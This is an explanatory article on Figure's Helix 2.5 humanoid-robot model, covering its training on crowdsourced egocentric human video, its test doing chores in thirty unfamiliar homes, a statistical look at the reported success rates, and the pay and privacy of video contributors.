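# Figure's Helix 2.5 and its test in thirty unfamiliar homes

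## Background: Figure, its robots and how they learn household work

On 17 September 2026 the American robotics company Figure presented Helix 2.5, a neural network that controls its humanoid robot, Figure 03. The company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, although Figure had collected no training data in any of them. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that the robot finished the whole chore in 56% of its attempts. Adcock (2026), Figure's founder, emphasized generalization, the ability to work in places the robot has never seen, and called it the "holy grail" of robotics.

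### The company and the robot

Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022 and runs it from San Jose, California. He previously co-founded an online recruitment marketplace and Archer Aviation, which makes electric air taxis. He is not a roboticist by training. He hired engineers from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

In September 2025 Figure (2025) announced that investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, had committed more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion. Part of the money was for collecting video of people, which later became central to Helix 2.5. A year later, Nvidia was in talks to invest another $1 billion, according to The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026).

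Figure's first humanoid, Figure 01, appeared in 2023. Its successor, Figure 02, worked at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, where, according to Fox, it handled more than 90,000 components for over 30,000 vehicles. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026) summarises a sceptical profile of Adcock that Forbes published in October 2026. According to the summary, Adcock had spoken publicly of a fleet of robots at BMW, but the 2025 pilot used one robot at a time, with a second on site to take over during charging. BMW did confirm the number of components. The profile also attributed much of the roughly fifteenfold rise in Figure's valuation over a year to fleets for BMW and the delivery company UPS that Figure had not yet deployed.

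The thirty-home test used Figure 03, a robot the company unveiled in 2025. Figure lists it at 5 feet 8 inches (173 cm) and 61 kg. It can carry 20 kg, walk at 1.2 metres a second, a little below a person's normal pace, and operate for five hours.

Its hands matter most for household work. Each has five fingers and a camera in the palm, so the robot can see what it is holding when its hand or a cupboard blocks the view from the cameras in its head. Sensors in the fingertips can detect a force of three grams, roughly the weight of a paperclip. Figure says this lets the control software distinguish a firm grip from one that is about to slip. The main cameras have twice the frame rate of Figure 02's, a quarter of the delay, and a 60% wider field of view per camera. Foam covers the places where the joints could pinch someone, and washable fabric covers the body. The robot recharges through coils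 in its feet when it steps onto a stand. Figure builds it at its own factory, BotQ, and said the first production line could make up to 12,000 robots a year.

### How a robot learns to fold a towel

Hand-written rules for folding cloth fail quickly. A programmer could tell the robot to find a corner of a towel, grip it, lift, and find the next corner. But a towel has no fixed shape and no single correct place to grasp, and a slip of one finger can bunch the material, as Figure explains in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*.

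Figure therefore trains a policy, a network that turns what the robot senses into movements. Many times a second, the policy receives the latest camera images, joint positions and fingertip readings, and computes the next small movement of the arms and fingers. Training adjusts the policy's weights, a very large set of numbers that it uses in place of any written description of a towel.

The usual way to adjust them is imitation learning: training a policy to reproduce recorded behaviour. The recordings consist of pairs, each holding what the robot sensed at one moment and the movement that followed. The training program shows the policy the first half of a pair, compares the movement it predicts with the recorded one, and changes the weights slightly to shrink the difference. A typical measure of that difference, over all the pairs, is

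prediction loss = average of (predicted movement − recorded movement)²

A low loss means that the policy's next movement resembles the one in the recording, but the towel may still not end up folded. A fold takes hundreds of movements in a row, and one bad pinch can spoil it. The towel may also slump into a shape unlike any in the recordings, leaving the policy no close example to copy.

Many of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. The operator folds the towel with the robot's own arms, so each camera image is paired with the movement a competent person chose at that instant. The data fit the robot exactly, but each hour of data takes an hour of someone's work and an hour of a robot's time. In *Helix*, its launch post for the first Helix model, Figure estimated that a single new behaviour took either hours of expert programming or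 thousands of demonstrations.

A policy trained only on towel recordings can only fold towels, and it can't take instructions. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "fold the towel", and outputs robot movements. Engineers often build one around a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from internet images and text what things look like and what people call them. The robot can then act on words that no operator has used with it. When Figure's engineers asked a robot running the first Helix to pick up "the desert item", it reached for a toy cactus.

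That earlier learning is an example of pretraining, a first, broad round of training before the model learns any particular chore. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on data for one purpose. To teach towel folding, engineers would take a network that has already learned a good deal about objects, or about how hands move, and continue its training on recordings of the task. If the pretraining was useful, they should need far fewer recordings.

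When engineers stop training a model, they save its weights as a checkpoint, and tests measure how this fixed version performs. For Helix 2.5, Figure made one checkpoint for each chore and used it unchanged in all thirty homes (박, 2026, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*). The towel-folding robot and the bed-making robot therefore had the same body and pretraining but different weights.

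### Why a home is harder than a factory

Engineers can arrange a factory around a robot. Parts arrive in the same rack, at the same height and in the same shape, and if the robot struggles, someone can move the rack. Living rooms all differ, and people won't rearrange them for a robot, so a household robot has to cope with new settings and objects. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from another robotics company, Physical Intelligence, ranks this as a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity.

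Much of what needs tidying is also soft. A duvet, like a towel, has no fixed shape and keeps moving after the robot lets go. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes a robot that has to correct wrinkles and bunched edges as the fabric settles after each pull. Robots also have to work in tight spaces. In the demonstration that accompanied *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, the robot had to step sideways between a coffee table and a couch while handling objects.

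Walking and handling objects at the same time is also difficult for a humanoid. An arm bolted to a table has a fixed base, but a humanoid shifts its centre of gravity when it picks up a laundry basket and changes what its hands can reach when it takes a step. Engineers traditionally avoided this difficulty by writing separate controllers for the legs and arms and switching between them, so the robot would walk, stop, steady its body, reach, grasp and then walk again. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* calls these handoffs slow and brittle. They are poorly suited to making a bed, where the robot has to pull one corner of the duvet, walk round to the other side and pull the next, often with little room between mattress and wall.

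### Helix and Helix 02

Figure showed the first Helix, a vision-language-action model for the upper body only, in February 2025. It combined a large network for interpreting scenes and language with a faster one for controlling the fingers, because large networks are too slow for finger control and fast ones contain little knowledge of the world.

The slow network, which the company calls System 2, is an openly available vision-language model with 7 billion weights. Seven to nine times a second, it takes in a camera image, the state of the wrists and fingers, and the instruction, and condenses the relevant information into a single list of numbers. The fast network, System 1, has only 80 million weights. It combines the latest list with the newest image and sends movement commands to the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. When the robot folds towels, System 2 would keep track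 of which towel to fold, and System 1 would correct the thumb's position as the hem slides.

Figure trained System 1 and System 2 together on about 500 hours of teleoperation. During training, the error in the predicted movements passed back through System 1 into System 2, so System 2 learned to produce output that System 1 could use. To pair the recordings with instructions, the engineers showed clips from the robot's cameras to another vision-language model and asked it what command would have led to the action. The finished Helix used one set of weights for everything, with no fine-tuning for individual chores. In that respect it was more general than the three later Helix 2.5 checkpoints.

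In the launch video, two robots put away groceries that neither had handled before. Figure also reported that Helix could pick up thousands of small household objects absent from its training data, but it published no success rate, so the claim is hard to assess. Over the following months, the company trained the same design to sort packages, fold towels and load a dishwasher. For the towels, Figure changed only the dataset. The robot learned to take towels from a mixed pile, put back the extra one if it grabbed two, and trace an edge with its thumb to find a corner. Figure presented this as proof that the design was general. The design did carry over from packages to cloth, though each chore still needed its own data.

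Helix 02 followed on 27 January 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Figure Unveils Helix 02* (2026). It extended control to the whole body. System 1 now read every sensor, including the palm cameras and fingertips, and set targets for every joint from the legs to the fingers. Figure also added a third network, System 0, beneath System 1 to keep the robot balanced as its joints move to those targets.

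Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning in more than 200,000 parallel virtual environments. In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions and receives higher scores for better ones. System 0 learned to follow more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, which the engineers had converted to the robot's joints. This taught it to move and stay upright, but not to do chores. The engineers also varied the simulated physics widely so that the network would also work on a real floor. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

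| Network | What it does | Weights | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the instruction | 7 billion | 7–9 |
| System 1 | Turns images and System 2's output into movements | 80 million | 200 |
| System 0 (from Helix 02) | Keeps balance and drives the motors | 10 million | 1,000 |

The numbers for the sizes of Systems 1 and 2 and the rate of System 2 come from the first Helix, because Figure gave no new ones with Helix 02.

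The main demonstration of Helix 02 was a four-minute kitchen job. The robot unloaded a dishwasher, carried the dishes across the room, stacked them in cabinets, then reloaded the dishwasher and started it. Figure counted 61 separate actions, with no human help. When its hands were full, the robot shut a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. The living-room video came a little over a month later. In another video, two robots reset a bedroom in under two minutes and made the bed together, each judging the other's next action from its movements. Figure chose which videos to publish and gave no count of failed attempts, so they show what the robot can do on a good run but not how often it succeeds.

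They also don't show whether the robot could have done the same somewhere else. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"* reports that Helix 02, like its predecessor, started from a pretrained vision-language model and then learned its work from data gathered in the places where it would operate. This applied to both the dishwasher and a logistics job that the robots kept up for 200 hours. Training this way is tolerable for a warehouse, because one round of recording can serve for years of identical shifts. A household robot trained the same way would need a crew to record towel folding in each customer's home before it could fold anything there.

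With Helix 2.5, Figure tried to do without that visit. The company started the network from random weights and pretrained it on Index, its dataset of videos of people doing everyday tasks. It then taught the network each chore in places other than the thirty test homes.

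## Figure's case: the test in thirty unfamiliar homes

On the day of the launch, Adcock wrote that Figure had built Helix 2.5 to find out whether a humanoid could enter a home it had never seen and immediately start working on its own, using its whole body. Figure reports that it could, for three chores, in a little over half of the attempts. The company calls this the first demonstration on such a scale of a humanoid generalizing zero-shot with its whole body, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Zero-shot here means that the homes and the objects in them were new to the robot, though Figure had already taught it each chore in other places.

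Figure regards the test as the first proof that a robot can learn whole-body skills from human experience and use them in new places, without engineers having to rebuild the skills each time, according to IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026). 腾讯科技 notes that the company does not claim to have solved the problem of the general-purpose humanoid. Adcock still called Helix 2.5 the most important project Figure has undertaken, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026).

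Figure picked the three chores because each combines several problems that roboticists often study separately. The robot has to find things, walk to them, handle them with two hands and keep its balance, all in real time. Roboticists call combining walking and handling locomanipulation. They call moving the body to get a better view active perception, such as leaning over to look for a toy behind a table leg. According to 腾讯科技, most earlier research on generalization avoided part of this by using fixed arms, or wheeled robots that need open floor to turn in. The chores also involve both hard objects and cloth, and they are jobs people want done. In its earlier post on the subject, Figure put tidying the living room near the top of the list of jobs for a home robot.

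### How Figure set up the trials

According to 爱范儿, Figure did not adapt the thirty homes for the test, and nobody controlled the robot remotely. The robot tidied around each home's own sofa, made the bed that was there and folded towels on whatever surface was available. Floors, lighting, bed frames and the space around the beds therefore differed between homes, as did the height and friction of the folding surfaces. Friction affects how far a towel slides when the robot pulls on it.

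Figure obtained the toys, towels and bedding separately before the trials. According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, an AI model compared them with the task data (the recordings Figure had used to teach the chores), and people then reviewed the result, to make sure that none of the test objects appeared in those recordings. Otherwise the robot might have been folding a towel it had already folded hundreds of times in training, and a success would have shown little about how it handles a new one.

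Before each trial, people made a mess without following a fixed plan. They threw toys onto the floor, sofa and tables, put down towels at any angle and with any creases, and pulled the bedding out of place. Each trial began from a different arrangement, so the robot couldn't succeed by repeating nearly the same movements every time. A policy can do that when engineers put objects back on marked spots between attempts, as they often do in a laboratory.

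People don't scatter toys at random, however. A tester who hopes the robot will succeed may unknowingly leave fewer of them under the furniture. Figure applied the same reset conditions to every policy it compared, and both 智东西 and 爱范儿 describe the evaluation as blind. In a blind test, the people who prepare and score a trial normally don't know which policy is controlling the robot. 智东西 uses the word "blind" for the comparison between Helix 2.5 and a version without pretraining.

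Blinding of that kind helps keep the comparison between the two policies fair, but it does less to make the 56% success rate reliable, because testers who are generous to both policies will raise both scores. The blinding would also have been hard to maintain, since the version without pretraining failed more than nine times in ten and an observer could soon have guessed which policy was which. Figure ran the test itself, so the 56% depends a good deal on how carefully its staff followed the rules.

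Under one of those rules, Figure chose the fixed checkpoint to report for each chore without using recordings or scores from the test. This kept luck in the test from inflating the reported success rate. Suppose engineers saved ten checkpoints of a policy, each with a true success rate of 56%, and tried each one 140 times. By luck alone, the best of the ten would score about 62% on average, so publishing only that score would overstate the robot's ability by about six percentage points.

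If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and Figure counted it as a failure, which is the right way to score a robot that is supposed to work alone. But the reported totals don't separate these failures from those in which the robot ran out of time or left something undone. The distinction matters to a household because having to stop a 61 kg robot is much more serious than finding a toy left on the carpet.

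### What counted as a finished chore

Each chore had its own completion rule and time limit:

| Chore | What the robot had to finish | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | Put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Folding towels | Fold four towels and put them all in a basket | 3 minutes per towel |
| Making the bed | Place two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet in the top third of the bed, and spread the duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and 1 minute per side of the duvet |

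The limits total 13 to 15 minutes for the toys, 12 minutes for the towels and 4 minutes for the bed.

Figure gave no partial credit in its main results. A robot that put away 14 of 15 toys failed the trial, as did one that picked up none. If the robot folded a towel neatly but left it on the table, it failed that towel and therefore the whole set of four. Whole-task success is a stricter measure than the share of toys or towels handled correctly, and it is closer to what someone who asked for a tidy room would care about.

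In other respects the rules were forgiving. Three minutes is a long time to fold a towel, and the reported rules include no penalty for fumbles corrected within the limit, so the robot could drop a toy, pick it up again and still succeed. The success rate therefore measures how often the robot finished and reveals little about how smoothly it worked.

Figure also graded the quality of the work. The grade for towels depended on the distance between corners that should meet. The grade for bedding depended on whether the pillows and duvet lay in the top third of the bed and how well they lined up.

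### What the video shows

Adcock posted about four hours of footage with the announcement. In one living room that 智东西 describes, Figure's staff deliberately scatter items around the room. The robot walks back and forth, picks them up one by one, puts them in a basket and sets the basket down in a corner. This takes about a minute and a half. If that run involved a full set of 13 toys, the robot took only about seven seconds for each, far less than the minute it was allowed.

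A person hands the robot the basket during this run. The help is minor, and the rule about stopping a trial would not cover it because it is not a safety intervention. But finding and fetching the basket is part of tidying a room, and here the robot did not have to do it. The completion rule for the living room covers only the toys, so a success shows that the robot can collect scattered objects, but not whether it could have organised the job from the start.

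The robot takes much longer to fold towels. It spreads each one out and folds it, smoothing the cloth as it goes. 智东西 saw almost no mistakes, but the four towels took more than five minutes. On the bed, the robot straightens the pillows first and then spreads the duvet. It also tucks in a corner that is hanging over the edge.

When the robot reaches for the last item in the living room, its first grasp fails, so it changes the angle of its approach and tries again without help. Figure reports that the robot also retries after failing to get hold of a duvet, first stepping back and taking up a new position. According to 腾讯科技, it sometimes walks round to the other side of the bed to finish.

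Recovery like this is difficult for a policy trained by imitation, because a failed grasp can leave it in a situation unlike any recording it learned from. The ability is especially valuable under whole-task scoring, since a robot that couldn't recover would have to get every pick-up right the first time in a chore with 13 or more. Figure credits much of this behaviour to pretraining on video of people. The footage shows that the robot can recover, but there are too few clips to establish how often it does.

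Four hours of video is also too short to show the whole test. The robot folded all four towels in 87 trials, and at a little over five minutes each, those trials alone would last more than seven hours. The robot did about 14 trials in each home, but the footage averages only eight minutes per home. Unless Figure sped up the video a great deal, it must have left out most of the test. Viewers therefore can't work out a success rate from the video, but it is much harder to dismiss than Figure's earlier short demonstrations, because a long record in many different rooms is harder to assemble from a few lucky runs.

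爱范儿's writer says many friends were unmoved by the video because they had seen robots fold towels and make beds before. The writer replies that they had not seen a robot do it in thirty homes that were all new to it. Judging that achievement requires the counts from the test as well as the video.

### The results

Figure reported 140 trials of each chore:

| Chore | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval if trials are independent |
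|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 | 62% | 54–70% |
| Tidying the living room | 56 of 140 | 40% | 32–48% |
| Making the bed | 94 of 140 | 67% | 59–75% |
| All three | 237 of 420 | 56% | 52–61% |

The last column is calculated from the counts and shows how far chance alone could plausibly have moved each result.

The robot failed 183 times, and 84 of those failures came from the living room. That chore has by far the most steps, and missing one toy is enough to fail it, so the low success rate does not mean that picking up a toy is harder than folding a towel. The gap of 22 percentage points between toys and towels is too large to put down to luck. The five-point gap between towels and beds could be luck, and towels could easily come out ahead if Figure repeated the test.

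The overall rate of 56% is an average of three quite different rates, so it depends on the mix of chores. Figure gave each chore equal weight. If it had run twice as many living-room trials, the same robot would have scored about 52%. The 40% living-room rate is more relevant to someone who mainly wants a robot to pick up after children.

### How precise the 56% is

Even if Figure had repeated the test with the same robot and the same rules, it would probably not have counted exactly 237 successes again. Statisticians describe this kind of variation with a standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. If every trial is independent of the others, like the toss of a coin, then for a success rate p measured over n trials

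standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.564 × 0.436 / 420) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate. Here that is 4.7 points, which gives a range from 52% to 61%.

But the trials were not independent, because Figure ran about 14 of them in each home. If a bed stands tight against a wall, the wall is in the robot's way every time it tries to make the bed. A slippery table affects every towel the robot folds on it. Several failures in a home are therefore a reason to expect another there, and the fourteenth trial in a home adds less information than a first trial in a new one.

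The within-home correlation, ρ, measures the strength of this effect. It is 0 when the result of one trial doesn't help predict the others in the same home, and 1 when every trial in a home ends the same way, so that one trial per home would have been enough.

The correlation changes the standard error as follows. Let σ² stand for the variance of a single trial, a measure of how much its result varies. If 14 trials are independent, the variance of their total is 14σ². If they are correlated, each trial also varies together with the 13 others, which adds 14 × 13 terms of size ρσ²:

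variance of a home's total = 14σ² + (14 × 13)ρσ² = 14σ² × (1 + 13ρ)

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, it equals 2.3. The standard error grows by the square root of that, about 1.5, to 3.7 percentage points, and the interval then runs from 49% to 64%. Figure's 420 trials give about as much precision as 183 independent ones.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption, since the published totals don't reveal the real one. It would mean that the robot's true success rate differs between homes with a standard deviation of about 16 points, so that many homes lie somewhere between 40% and 72%. That seems plausible for homes with different beds, floors and tables, but the real spread could be smaller or larger. Other values give these results:

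| Assumed correlation within a home | Equivalent number of independent trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 52–61% |
| 0.1 | 183 | 49–64% |
| 0.3 | 86 | 46–67% |
| 1 | 30 | 39–74% |

Using a single correlation for all 14 trials is also a simplification. Two attempts at the same bed probably have more in common than an attempt at the bed and an attempt at the towels, which used different checkpoints. Clustering has a smaller effect on the results for a single chore, because each home had only four or five trials of it on average. A correlation of 0.1 would widen each chore's interval by about a sixth.

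The narrow interval is good enough for describing how the robot performs in these thirty homes. Figure's claim, however, is about homes the robot has never entered. Predicting its performance in another group of similar homes requires the wider interval, which allows for the chance that these thirty were easier or harder than usual. Neither interval allows for the way Figure chose the homes. The calculation treats them as a random sample, but a company that needs to rent homes and bring in a humanoid robot can hardly choose them at random.

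The basic finding holds even under the most pessimistic assumption in the table, under which the robot still finishes well over a third of its chores in homes that are new to it. The uncertainty matters more for claims such as "the robot succeeds more often than it fails", which only the narrow interval supports.

Results for each home would settle much of this, but the reported counts are only by chore. The closest thing to a breakdown by home comes from the launch video, in which Adcock and Corey Lynch, who directs Figure's AI work, say that the robot succeeded at least once in each of the thirty homes, according to 爱范儿. This rules out a home in which the robot failed at everything, but little else, because in a home where it finishes only one chore in five, 14 trials would still produce at least one success about 96% of the time.

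Very different patterns would therefore fit Figure's reported results. The robot may have succeeded about eight times out of 14 in nearly every home. Or it may have succeeded about 12 times in half of the homes and about four times in the rest, a correlation of roughly 0.3. In the first case, every buyer could expect a similarly mediocre robot. In the second, some would get a fairly useful robot and others one that usually fails, and Figure would need to find out what makes a home difficult.

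## Figure's case: learning from video of people, then from task data

Figure attributes the robot's performance in unfamiliar homes mainly to what the network had learned before anyone taught it a chore. According to 腾讯科技's summary, Figure reasons that language models kept improving because the internet held an enormous amount of human writing to learn from. Robots have no comparable store of behaviour, so Figure set out to build one from recordings of people.

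Figure presented this plan in September 2025 in *Project Go-Big*, which describes the gap as the lack of a "YouTube for robot behaviors". YouTube has plenty of videos of people cleaning, but the camera is often across the room, and editors cut the dull parts. A robot sees its work from its own head and has to do every step. Figure therefore collects egocentric video, which people record from their own point of view as they work.

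The argument also favours robots with a human shape. Figure 03 is built much like a person, so a video of someone opening a drawer shows roughly what the robot would see and do. A wheeled robot with a single gripper could copy less of what the person does. Unlike teleoperation, filming people doesn't require a robot.

### From Brookfield's homes to the Index app

Figure's first large source of video was Brookfield, an asset manager that owns more than 100,000 homes, as well as offices and warehouses. Figure recorded people going about their business in some of the homes and used the video, without any robot demonstrations, to teach Helix to walk through cluttered rooms. When someone told the robot to go to the fridge, it found its own way there.

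Navigation is probably the easiest skill to take from video. Helix controlled the robot's walking with velocity commands, which come down to three numbers:

command = (forward speed, sideways speed, turning speed)

A head-mounted camera moves with the person wearing it, so software can estimate all three numbers from the video. The robot's legs are different, but it can take the same route if another controller works out the footsteps. Towel folding is much harder to copy because it depends on where ten fingers are and how hard they press. The result showed that a humanoid can learn from human video alone, but in a case where the person's movement and the robot's command are almost the same.

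In 2026 Figure moved from collecting video in Brookfield's buildings to collecting it from anyone willing to install an app. It released the app quietly in May under another name and relaunched it as Index on 25 August, according to 爱范儿. Figure had earlier tried to buy data, but its *Introducing Index* reports that vendors couldn't supply enough quantity, variety or quality. Contributors, whom Figure calls Creators, film themselves at home or at work. People can also use the app to book a contributor to come to their home and record the chores, as 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026) explains. The tasks include making beds, changing engine oil and cleaning up cat litter.

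By the relaunch, people in 108 countries had downloaded the app 264,000 times, and about 44,000 people used it each week. Contributors had uploaded 16 million videos, for which Figure had paid $15 million. The company promised to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing over the next 12 months and said it was on a path to a hundredfold expansion.

Video was arriving at a rate of 30 minutes every second. Figure equates this with 4.9 years of human work a day, and the arithmetic is correct:

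30 minutes × 86,400 seconds = 2,592,000 minutes = 43,200 hours

43,200 hours ÷ 24 = 1,800 days ≈ 4.9 years

These are years of round-the-clock video. A day's uploads would equal almost 22 working years of 2,000 hours each. At this rate, Index takes in 500 hours, the amount of teleoperation data used to train the first Helix, in about 17 minutes.

For 44,000 people to send that much, each would have to upload nearly seven hours of video a week. By early September the rate had risen to 35 minutes a second, and later that month Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reported more than 115,000 weekly users. Uploads had grown by a sixth while the number of users had more than doubled, which would cut the average to about three hours a week. Perhaps the newcomers film much less, or the August rate may have been a peak, since 爱范儿 describes it as a level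 that uploads reached at one point.

Variety matters more than volume for generalization. 张 (2026), in *机器人开始向更多人类买数据*, contrasts picking up a cup ten thousand times in one room with picking one up once in each of ten thousand kitchens, shops and warehouses. Figure reports that every 1,000 hours of Index contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments, or about one environment for every nine hours of video. A second 1,000 hours may not add another 116 environments, because the same contributors may keep filming in the same kitchens.

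Other companies want this material too. Yao Maoqing, who runs the Chinese data supplier 觅蜂科技, told 张 that robotics companies mostly talked about datasets of around 10,000 hours in early 2025, and that some customers now ask for ten million. Yao said the market already has too much footage of people folding clothes, and buyers may now need footage of plumbing, car repair and hairdressing. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that three leading AI labs are customers of Memories.ai, a startup that pays gig workers for first-person video.

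### Turning uploads into a dataset

Paying for video attracts some bad uploads. A contributor could film a wall or wash the same cup repeatedly. Figure processes uploads in five stages, and the first two deal mostly with quality and cheating. Automatic filters check the technical quality of the file, the picture and the content. Human analysts then check samples of each user's uploads for deliberate attempts to get past the filters.

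The next stage removes near-duplicates. A network converts each segment of video into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar scenes. A common way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is close to 0 when they have little in common. Figure discards a segment if it is too similar to video it has already accepted, but has not said which measure or cut-off it uses. The choice matters. A loose cut-off would let in all forty washes of the cup, while a very strict one might throw away the small differences between two crumpled towels that a robot needs to learn.

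Figure then rebalances the remaining videos so that the chores people find easiest to film don't dominate. It sets a quota for each task and considers how well a video matches the task its contributor selected. It also clusters the embeddings, because a label such as "wash the dishes" can cover both a full sink and a single pan.

None of the three chores in the thirty-home test made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, according to 爱范儿. But the dataset is very large. At the August rate, 1.9% of a single day's uploads would be about 820 hours, more than all the teleoperation data for the first Helix.

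In the last stage, Figure generates captions at several levels of detail. A caption for a whole video might read "make the bed", while a more detailed one might describe the moment when the person pulls up a corner of the duvet. Captions let a network connect the actions in a video with the words for them.

Figure has not published how much video is left after all this. The 30 minutes a second is therefore the amount contributors send in, and the network may train on much less.

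### A video contains no robot commands

Imitation learning needs robot movements as well as images. A teleoperation recording has both, but a video of a person folding a towel has only the images, so engineers have to supply the movements.

They can begin with hand tracking. Software estimates where the wrist and finger joints are in each frame, corrects for the movement of the camera, and takes the difference between frames:

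movement ≈ hand position in the next frame − hand position in this frame

The estimate gets worse when a duvet hides the fingers. Ordinary video also doesn't record how hard the person squeezes, so it provides no training data for touch sensors like those in Figure 03's fingertips.

A human hand position is not yet a command for a robot, whose fingers have different lengths and bend differently. Retargeting converts one into the other. For each frame, a program searches for the robot's joint angles, q, that bring its fingertips as close as possible to the person's:

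choose q to minimise the sum over all fingertips of (robot fingertip position at q − human fingertip position)²

The search has to stay within the limits of the robot's joints. Even a good match can fail in practice, for example if the robot's finger is too thick to slip under a hem.

Some engineers instead use a network to predict the actions missing from video of people. They first train it on robot recordings to predict which command led from one image to the next. They then run it on the video of people and use its predictions as labels. In another version, the network learns to represent whatever changed between two frames as a short code, and to predict these codes. The codes can't control a robot until later training on robot data connects them to real joints.

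Sensors on the person's body avoid much of the guesswork. According to its job advertisement *Helix Data Creator*, Figure pays people in Los Angeles $30 an hour to wear sensor equipment and guide robots through human-like motions. But Figure has to provide the equipment. Index collects mainly video, as 张 notes, so it is easier to expand.

Figure has said that the network in Project Go-Big turned video into velocity commands, and that the company used retargeting to train Helix 02's balance controller. For Helix 2.5, neither the post on Index nor the detailed press accounts of the launch explain how the network learned hand movements from video, or establish whether it predicted movements at all during pretraining. It could, for example, have learned to predict future images and produced its first robot commands only when Figure fine-tuned it.

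Figure pretrained the network on Index alone. If the labels also came only from Index, a network trained on robot recordings can't have produced them. They could still have come from hand tracking, with or without retargeting, or been codes that the network learned by itself.

### Pretraining from random weights

Helix 2.5 started from random weights instead of a vision-language model, so it initially could not distinguish a towel from a table. It had to learn from Index what household objects look like, how they move and what people do with them. The captions were its most likely source of language.

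Starting this way has a drawback. A vision-language model's training data covers far more of the world than any collection of household videos, and that broader knowledge helped the first Helix connect "desert" with a toy cactus. Figure hasn't shown whether Helix 2.5 can make such connections. The advantage is that internet pretraining can't explain the results in the thirty homes.

How much a robot can learn from video of people may depend on the order of training. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Physical Intelligence pretrained models first and added human video afterwards. The video helped most when the pretraining had covered many tasks, places and types of robot. With enough variety in pretraining, a model could use human video to tidy a home it had never seen.

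The researchers also examined the model's embeddings. Without pretraining, the embeddings for images of people and images of robots formed two separate groups. As pretraining became more diverse, the groups overlapped more and the model performed better. Physical Intelligence attributes the change entirely to more, and more varied, robot data.

Figure used the opposite order. It pretrained its network only on video of people and introduced the robot's body later, through a narrower set of recordings. Physical Intelligence's result supports the idea that robots can learn from human video, but it does not directly support this order. Other researchers also centre training on human behaviour. *Being-H0.5*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, treats traces of human interaction as a common "mother tongue" for robots with different bodies.

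### Fine-tuning: one policy for each chore

After pretraining, Figure fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each chore. In this step, the network had to connect what it had learned from people to Figure 03's joints and sensors, including palm cameras and fingertip sensors that have no equivalent in head-camera video. Figure credits pretraining with most of the result, because a policy trained on the same task data without it succeeded in only about 9% of trials.

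Helix 2.5 still needed the task data. Nobody has reported that the pretrained network could fold a towel before fine-tuning, and a fourth chore would presumably need its own recordings and policy. But Helix 2.5 needed only three sets of recordings for this test, one for each chore, whereas Helix 02's method would have required 90, one for each chore in each home.

Each set was also smaller. Helix 2.5 used half as much task data to reach a success rate similar to that of a Helix 02 policy trained on data from the place where Figure tested it, according to 智东西. Figure summarises this as half the cost of specifying a behaviour and thirty times the range of deployment, where "thirty times" compares thirty homes with one location.

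The first is hard to interpret because the published accounts don't give the amount of task data either model used. Half of 20 hours would be a modest effort for each new chore, but half of 2,000 would still be a big project. The accounts also don't specify whether people recorded the data by teleoperation, with sensor equipment or in some other way.

The accounts of Helix 2.5 also omit the size of the model and the total number of hours in the pretraining data. At the upload rate of 30 minutes of video a second, four months would produce about 5.2 million hours, which is a rough ceiling. The true total by late August was probably well below that, because the app started from nothing and Figure discards some of the video. Without the hours of video and task data, outsiders can't work out how much filming it takes to replace an hour of robot recordings, and so can't tell whether the method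 saves money.

### Contributors' pay and privacy

Figure had paid contributors $15 million by late August, or about 94 cents per video. If they had uploaded 5.2 million hours, they would have earned a little under $3 an hour on average. The true total was probably lower, so the average was probably higher, but Figure has not published an average or typical hourly rate for Index. An average would also hide large differences between contributors, who live in 108 countries where the same payment can be worth very different amounts.

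Figure is only one buyer in a growing market. Tech Brew's *The next AI gold rush is your laundry pile* reports that some companies pay pennies for recordings of everyday life. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes men and women who earn money by filming their housework. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) describes Indian factory workers who wear cameras on request, with the ultimate aim that robots will take over the work. Employees may find it harder to refuse such a request than to ignore an app.

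Koetsier makes a similar point in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Bet*, writing that Index's contributors are training their own replacements. Figure openly says that people come to clean your house today and that a robot will eventually do everything.

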